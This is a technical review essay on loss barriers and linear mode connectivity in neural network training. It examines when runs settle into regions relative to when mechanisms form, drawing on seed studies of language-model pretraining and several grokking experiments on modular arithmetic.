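Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pretraining overfits a model to its original data and makes it brittle. Whatever the cause, sensitivity to a small disturbance does not show that a model lacks useful features. This sensitivity may help explain why BERT fine-tuning runs can end up in separate clusters even though they start from the same heavily pretrained model.

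### Whether a run settles when a mechanism forms

A run can settle into one region long before its mechanism changes. In the two-feature model where weight decay slowly moves the network from the first feature to the second, any two copies are linearly connected no matter when they split. A spawning experiment would therefore show that the run had settled at step 0, and would not detect the later shift between features.

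Real classifiers also have much left to learn when they settle into a region. ResNet-20's test error then falls by two thirds, and the features in its tangent kernel keep improving for tens of epochs. Some of this may be refinement of existing mechanisms, and nobody in these experiments checked which features the networks relied on before and after. But it would be surprising if a ResNet-50 that still misclassifies 55 per cent of its test images already had every mechanism of the final network.

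A weaker and more plausible claim is that settling determines which mechanism the network will eventually have, even if that mechanism forms later. The BERT runs that mostly stay in one cluster from the middle of fine-tuning fit this claim. One could test it by splitting a BERT run into two copies at many steps and scoring each finished pair on HANS, the set of sentences that exposes reliance on word overlap. If the claim is right, the copies should start to share a heuristic at about the split step where the barrier between them disappears.

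Even then, the loss barrier would not fully show when the outcome is fixed. Di Carlo and colleagues found that a bump in curvature between copies remains after the loss barrier disappears. Lin and Wang's experiment, which briefly changes the weight penalty during grokking, comes closer to a direct test because it tracks copies through a known transition.

### Separate seeds in language-model pretraining

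Repeated pretraining runs offer another way to compare the two events. Separately trained networks usually have barriers between them, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still lists only two settings where researchers commonly see linear connectivity: when networks share an early run, and after permutation alignment. If mechanisms depended closely on the region a run ends in, we might expect runs with different seeds to develop differently.

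The timing of changes during training generally varies little between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. On four of the eight multiple-choice tasks, every model stayed at about chance level. On the other four, performance began to improve at around step 1,000 of 143,000, whatever the seed or size. The researchers also used summaries of the weights, such as their overall size, to fit a statistical model that divides each run into five stages. For the models with 160 million parameters, the second change of stage came at about step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 800 steps between seeds.

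The largest models, with 410 million parameters, were less regular. Two of the ten seeds had spikes in loss, returned to earlier stages and finished with worse scores. The timing of the early stages also varied widely among the other eight.

The seeds passed through the same stages but did not arrive at the same answers. Their agreement on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early agreement was high because all the models began with the same wrong default answer.

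Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined five of these seeds more closely. They compared the probabilities that the models assign to the next token, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They describe four phases:

| Steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models are doing |
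|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost constant | giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | starting to use context |
| from 2,000 | rises slowly in larger models | using context more effectively |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models improved while becoming less alike. The last phase begins at about the time the models form induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues inferred this timing from how much the models benefit from a longer context, and did not examine the circuit in each seed. They suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. The smallest models never became more alike again.

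Neither study measured linear barriers. If the barriers between these seeds resemble those between the GPT-2 seeds, models in separate regions acquire similar abilities at similar times, which would be evidence against using the region to infer the mechanism. Every seed used the same learning-rate schedule, which may explain part of the common timing. Van der Wal and colleagues leave open whether the stage changes in their statistical model correspond to the formation of particular circuits, and note that the early changes may be too uniform across seeds to reveal such a link.

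For a more direct comparison, one could split a run at the checkpoints saved at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000, train the copies with different data orders, and record when induction heads appear in each. If, for most seeds, the barrier between finished copies first disappeared at a split well before or well after the heads appeared, knowing when a run settles would be of little use for dating the circuit.

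## What barrier measurements show about grokking

In grokking, the checkpoints from before and after the jump both fit the training data, which avoids the main difficulty of comparing them. The choice of baseline hardly matters, and Lubana and colleagues' conjecture applies. For modular addition, researchers also have a detailed account of the later network's circuit, so they can check for a change of mechanism without relying on the barrier.

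However, researchers need to identify the circuit in each kind of network. McCracken and colleagues note that, for addition modulo n, earlier studies found about n/2 frequencies in one-layer networks without attention and far fewer in one-layer transformers.

Grokking can also happen where no barrier is possible, so delayed generalisation alone is no reason to expect one. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found grokking in logistic regression, where they could define the memorising and generalising solutions exactly. It appears when the training points are close to the limit at which a flat boundary can separate them from the origin. The loss is then almost flat in some directions, and training stays near a poor solution for a long time before it reaches the best one. Because logistic loss is convex on any dataset, the loss along a straight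 line between two checkpoints can't rise above the linear interpolation between their losses, on training or test data.

### A circuit that forms before accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the problems in addition modulo 113. The finished network relied on five frequencies, each a different speed of rotation around a circle. Keeping only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry these frequencies halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

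Knowing the five frequencies let them track the circuit through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the output, so it falls as the circuit becomes useful. Excluded loss is the training loss when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

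| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network memorises its training problems in the first phase, builds the circuit in the second and removes the memorised answers in the third. Most of the change in how it answers training problems therefore comes before the jump in test accuracy. Someone who chose checkpoints by test accuracy might compare epochs 9,400 and 14,000, but the circuit is already present in both. The circuit forms between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, and test accuracy differs little between those two checkpoints.

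A simplified example shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, where one group of neurons stores memorised answers and another computes the rule. On every training problem, either group alone scores the right answer 10 points above each of the 112 wrong ones. The early checkpoint uses only the memorising group and the late checkpoint uses only the rule group, with all the unused group's weights set to zero.

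At the midpoint between the checkpoints, each group's weights are half their original size in both layers, so each group contributes a quarter of its original lead. The combined lead is 5 points, and the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.56, even though every training answer is still right. The barrier is only 0.017 between either endpoint and a checkpoint taken halfway through the change, when each group contributes a lead of 5 points.

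When one mechanism gradually replaces another, there can therefore be a clear barrier between distant checkpoints and almost none between closer ones. The barrier in this example comes only from weaker scores, as in the very wide networks that Ito and colleagues averaged. In real networks, the two mechanisms share embeddings and neurons, so the barriers could be higher or lower.

Nanda and colleagues measure restricted and excluded loss at individual checkpoints. One could also measure them for mixtures of two checkpoints, to see whether the rule, the memorised answers or both fail in the middle. Part of any barrier could come from rescaling, because the sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply afterwards.

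### Lines from memorising to generalising weights

The closest published work to a direct before-and-after test is *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, by Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023). They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five objects. For checkpoints throughout a run, they plotted loss and accuracy along a line from each checkpoint in the direction of the weights just after grokking.

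With 30 per cent of the addition problems used for training, the plots show two minima in training loss, and only one of them also has low validation loss. The network is at the other minimum while it memorises. Notsawo and colleagues conclude that the network groks when it escapes from this local minimum, and that a "valley of bad solutions" separates memorisation from generalisation. They saw no obstacles along lines in a random direction.

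This is good evidence that the training loss rises somewhere between the two kinds of solution, but the paper gives no barrier heights. The lines may also miss the later checkpoint, because the researchers rescaled each neuron's part of the direction to match the size of that neuron's weights, which makes plots comparable. Suppose two neurons have one weight each, and training moves the weights from (4, 1) to (2, 2). Rescaling turns the changes of −2 and +1 into −4 and +1, so the line passes through (2, 1.5) and (0, 2) but never reaches the later checkpoint at (2, 2).

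It is less clear how the run gets from one low-loss point to the other. Curvature along the run was mostly positive or close to zero, as expected if the network were moving along a valley. But the run also had slingshots, which are sudden spikes in training loss during which the weights jump and the smallest curvature turns negative. The network might cross a region of high loss during these spikes. Limiting the size of the gradient made the spikes smaller and slowed generalisation but did not prevent it, so generalisation does not seem to require large jumps.

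Notsawo and colleagues urge caution about inferring the shape of a loss landscape with hundreds of thousands of dimensions from a single line. Their plots also lack matched controls. I have found no numerical height for the training-loss barrier between a memorising and a generalising checkpoint of the same run. Measuring it would take little compute, since it only requires evaluating the training loss along the unscaled line between two saved checkpoints.

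### Short changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang measured far more barriers in grokking, but between branches of a run and not between its earlier and later checkpoints. Their main experiments used three tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Runs | Starting points for branches | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two numbers are both odd or both even, or one of each | 304 | 30 | 8,119 | 81,190 |
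| Find the parity of 3 hidden bits among 50 | 550 | 24 | 8,975 | 89,750 |
| Add two numbers modulo 67 | 570 | 16 | 6,832 | 68,320 |
| Total | | 70 | 23,926 | 239,260 |

Every 25 epochs along the plateau, they saved the complete training state, including the optimiser's memory and the random-number generator. From each saved state they started ten branches. Each branch had a 500-epoch pulse in which they raised or lowered weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25 from its usual value (5.0, 1.5 and 2.0 for the three tasks). Training then continued as before, and they recorded when each branch generalised.

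Early pulses had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Later pulses sped up generalisation when they raised weight decay and delayed it when they lowered weight decay, with larger changes having larger effects. In one run on the first task, this pattern appeared between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. Without a pulse, the network reached 95 per cent test accuracy at about epoch 9,600.

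Lin and Wang compared the undisturbed run with each branch, using the checkpoint at which each first reached 95 per cent test accuracy. They computed the test loss at 51 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two checkpoints, and defined the barrier as the largest excess over the chord joining the endpoint losses. Later pulses left lower barriers, and the barrier was already close to zero for pulses applied well before test accuracy began to rise. On the first task, the barrier dropped quickly around the time the effects on timing became orderly, and stronger pulses left higher barriers. The paper shows barrier heights only in charts.

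Late pulses could therefore still speed up or slow down generalisation, but they no longer led to a solution behind a loss barrier. Lin and Wang compare this to a ball rolling down a valley that gets deeper and narrower. They consider it consistent with the slow drift under weight decay that Boursier and colleagues describe.

The timing was different for modular addition, where the barriers were already low well before the effects of the pulses became orderly, so the two changes are not a single event. One possible reason is that the addition runs may have had training-loss barriers that Lin and Wang did not measure, since they report only test-loss barriers for the three main tasks. In their experiment with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, also on modular addition, the change showed up in the training-loss barrier and hardly at all in the test-loss barrier.

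Training and test barriers can differ in this way because the endpoints fit the training data completely but still get one test problem in twenty wrong. If the two networks make different mistakes, averaging the networks could correct some of those mistakes, which would offset other increases in the test loss.

It is harder to settle whether later branches just had less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this in their spawning experiments by giving every pair a full-length run after the split. Lin and Wang instead compared pulses only 500 epochs apart in three runs on the first task, and followed the branches for several thousand epochs. The earlier pulses visibly changed the direction of training, while the later ones hardly did. The 500-epoch difference in remaining time is unlikely to explain this, though the evidence is a two-dimensional projection of a few runs.

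The selection of runs also limits what we can conclude. For the first task, the researchers trained 1,000 networks. Only 177 ended with at least 95 per cent test accuracy, and 105 of those also had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. They used the first 30 of these. For the second task, they used all 24 runs that qualified out of 508. The results for these tasks therefore describe unusually clean cases of grokking. The researchers did not screen the modular addition runs, which gave the most consistent results.

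Some branches had not reached 95 per cent test accuracy by epoch 40,000, so they have no barrier measurement. This was common in some runs on the first task. If the pulses that diverted training most also tended to prevent generalisation, the average measured barrier for those pulses would be too low.

The first task gives unusually direct evidence about whether a run settles on a region at the same time as its mechanism forms. In four runs, Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to measure how well the network would do if it used only the part of its output that follows the parity rule. This loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss, and until then the pattern for the rule was almost absent from the last hidden layer. The pulses had an orderly effect about 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90 per cent test accuracy, and the barriers had collapsed around the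 same time. So the run seems to have settled on a region thousands of epochs before the rule was detectable, though these measures might have missed some preparation in earlier layers.

Every barrier in this study is between two networks that have already generalised. A barrier near zero means that a pulse did not send training to a separate generalising solution. It does not show whether there is a barrier between the generalising networks and the memorising network on the plateau.

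### Curved paths between grokked networks

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, looked for low-loss paths between grokked networks that started from different random weights. They trained pairs of two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and joined each pair using a layer-by-layer method from their earlier work. Along the paths, loss on the combined training and validation problems stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85 per cent. They repeated this ten times with similar results.

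From this they conjecture that all settings of the weights with a loss below 0.0015 form a single connected region. Ten successful searches make this plausible but cannot prove it. The paths are curved, so there could still be high barriers on the straight lines between the same networks. As with the branches above, the networks at both ends of each path generalise.

Tian and colleagues propose a theory of grokking based on these regions. The training problems define one low-loss region, and the validation problems define another that partly overlaps it. Networks that generalise lie in the overlap. According to the theory, a network groks when it first enters the part of the training region outside the overlap and reaches the overlap only much later. In their run, the training loss kept falling from about 0.002 to 0.0002 after training accuracy had reached 100 per cent, so the loss could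 still drive changes in the network's weights. The run used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but no weight decay.

In one experiment, the researchers changed only how they divided the problems between the training and validation sets. Addition gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), and a random split often puts one in the training set and the other in the validation set. When the researchers always kept the two together, still using half the problems for training, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions.

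The likely reason is that the network had fewer distinct facts to learn from. A random half of the problems includes at least one of (a, b) and (b, a) for about 75 per cent of such pairs, while the symmetry-preserving split includes only 50 per cent. Tian and colleagues tested this by varying the split in two ways:

| Change to the split | No full grokking | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a random training set | 40% of problems (64% of pairs covered) | 45% of problems (70% covered) |
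| Share of pairs kept together | 70% kept together (65% covered) | 60% kept together (68% covered) |

Grokking starts at about the same coverage in both cases, which supports the explanation well but makes the experiment weaker evidence for the theory of misaligned regions. In the paper's classification, a network that only memorises has both misaligned regions and too little data. The symmetry-preserving split therefore shows that grokking needs enough information, but not that aligned regions prevent it.

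The effect of the split also depends on the network. In Lin and Wang's modular addition task, the dataset includes only one order of each pair, so no training problem is the mirror image of a test problem. The networks still grokked consistently when trained on only a quarter of the problems. Their architecture adds the two numbers' representations together, so it gives the same answer in either order without having to learn to do so. The networks were also trained with strong weight decay.

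The evidence that alignment prevents grokking is indirect. Tian and colleagues trained networks to compute powers modulo 1,997 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and widened the range of numbers in the problems. As the range widened, fewer settings led to memorisation and more led to training and validation accuracy rising together. They take this as a sign that the two regions were becoming better aligned. No setting produced grokking at any range, but some did with a modulus of 997.

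The researchers also tried to find the non-overlapping part of the training region directly, by lowering the training loss while raising the validation loss. This was easy with little data and became harder with more. But with the most data, the networks hardly learned the training problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may reflect a general difficulty in training. They did not measure the volume of the regions or their overlap.

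The runs that failed to grok also had slingshots, so a spike in training loss does not mean that a network has reached a generalising solution. Some frequencies in their outputs were also stronger than others, though much less clearly than in grokked networks, so early signs of a periodic circuit do not guarantee that the circuit will take over.

### Basins ranked by the local learning coefficient

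Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move between competing basins. They rank the basins by a quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the solution. As ε shrinks,

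V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m a whole number that matters much less than λ. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, because many nearby settings do almost equally well.

For example, if a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss at most ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can vary without changing the loss. The settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. When no direction is free, λ is half the number of weights.

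The coefficient matters in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. For a region U around a solution w*, the free energy after n training examples is

F(U) = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n

The integral runs over U, Lₙ is the average loss on the examples, and φ is the probability of each setting before training. Lower free energy means higher probability. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller λ is more probable, by a factor of roughly n to the power of the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the factor is about a million.

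This ranks solutions but does not predict when training will move from one to another, because n in the formula is the number of examples, which stays fixed throughout a grokking run. Cullen and colleagues therefore studied the movement separately by estimating λ during training. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and a squaring activation function on addition modulo 53. Across 100 seeds, λ rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy increased and training accuracy stayed the same. They estimated λ from training data alone, so it can reveal a change that does not appear in the training loss.

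Their formulas give weaker support for the ranking. With p the modulus and K the number of hidden neurons, the memorising solution has a λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, and the generalising solution has a λ of ½K(3p − 1). For the network above, the memorising value is between about 2,800 and 27,100 and the generalising value is about 80,900, whereas the theory of grokking requires the generalising value to be lower.

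However, the two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights, while the generalising formula counts both layers and assumes that no hidden neuron is redundant. Cullen and colleagues describe the generalising value as a general reference and note that λ is lower if the network effectively uses fewer neurons. The network would have to use 343 or fewer neurons for λ to fall below the upper limit for memorising. Yet they found that the final λ grew in proportion to width, which suggests that wider networks use more of their neurons. The measured fall in λ is therefore better evidence than the formulas.

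A basin in this theory is a neighbourhood of a solution, and two basins need not have a barrier on the straight line between them. Consider a network with three weights:

f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The target is always 0, and each input is independently 1 or −1. The average squared error is a²(b₁² + b₂²). Near (a, b₁, b₂) = (1, 0, 0), the error is small only if both b₁ and b₂ are small, so λ = 1. Near (0, 0, 0), a small a is enough, so λ = ½. The loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between these points, so λ can fall without a barrier. Cullen and colleagues did not measure barriers.

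For the same reason, their competing basins do not contradict the single connected region that Tian and colleagues propose. Different parts of one region can have different values of λ. The conjectured region also contains only networks with low loss on both training and validation problems, so it excludes the memorising network.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as "confinement, barrier growth, escape". "Barrier growth" here means an increase, during the plateau, in curvature at right angles to the path of training. This is closer to the entropic barriers of Di Carlo and colleagues than to a rise in loss between two checkpoints, and it could occur whether or not there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them.

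### Sudden changes in language models

We are not aware of any direct measurement of a barrier across a known transition in a language model. Such transitions include the formation of induction heads and the stage at which models such as BERT fairly suddenly start to link grammatically related words. Researchers have tracked both changes through attention patterns and test scores, and could measure barriers by interpolating between the same checkpoints.

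Barrier measurements would be harder to interpret for induction heads than for grokking, because a language model's training loss is still falling when induction heads form. Induction heads also form fairly early in training, when barriers may be common even without a transition, as they were in Frankle's image classifiers. The measurements would therefore need matched controls from just before and just after the change.
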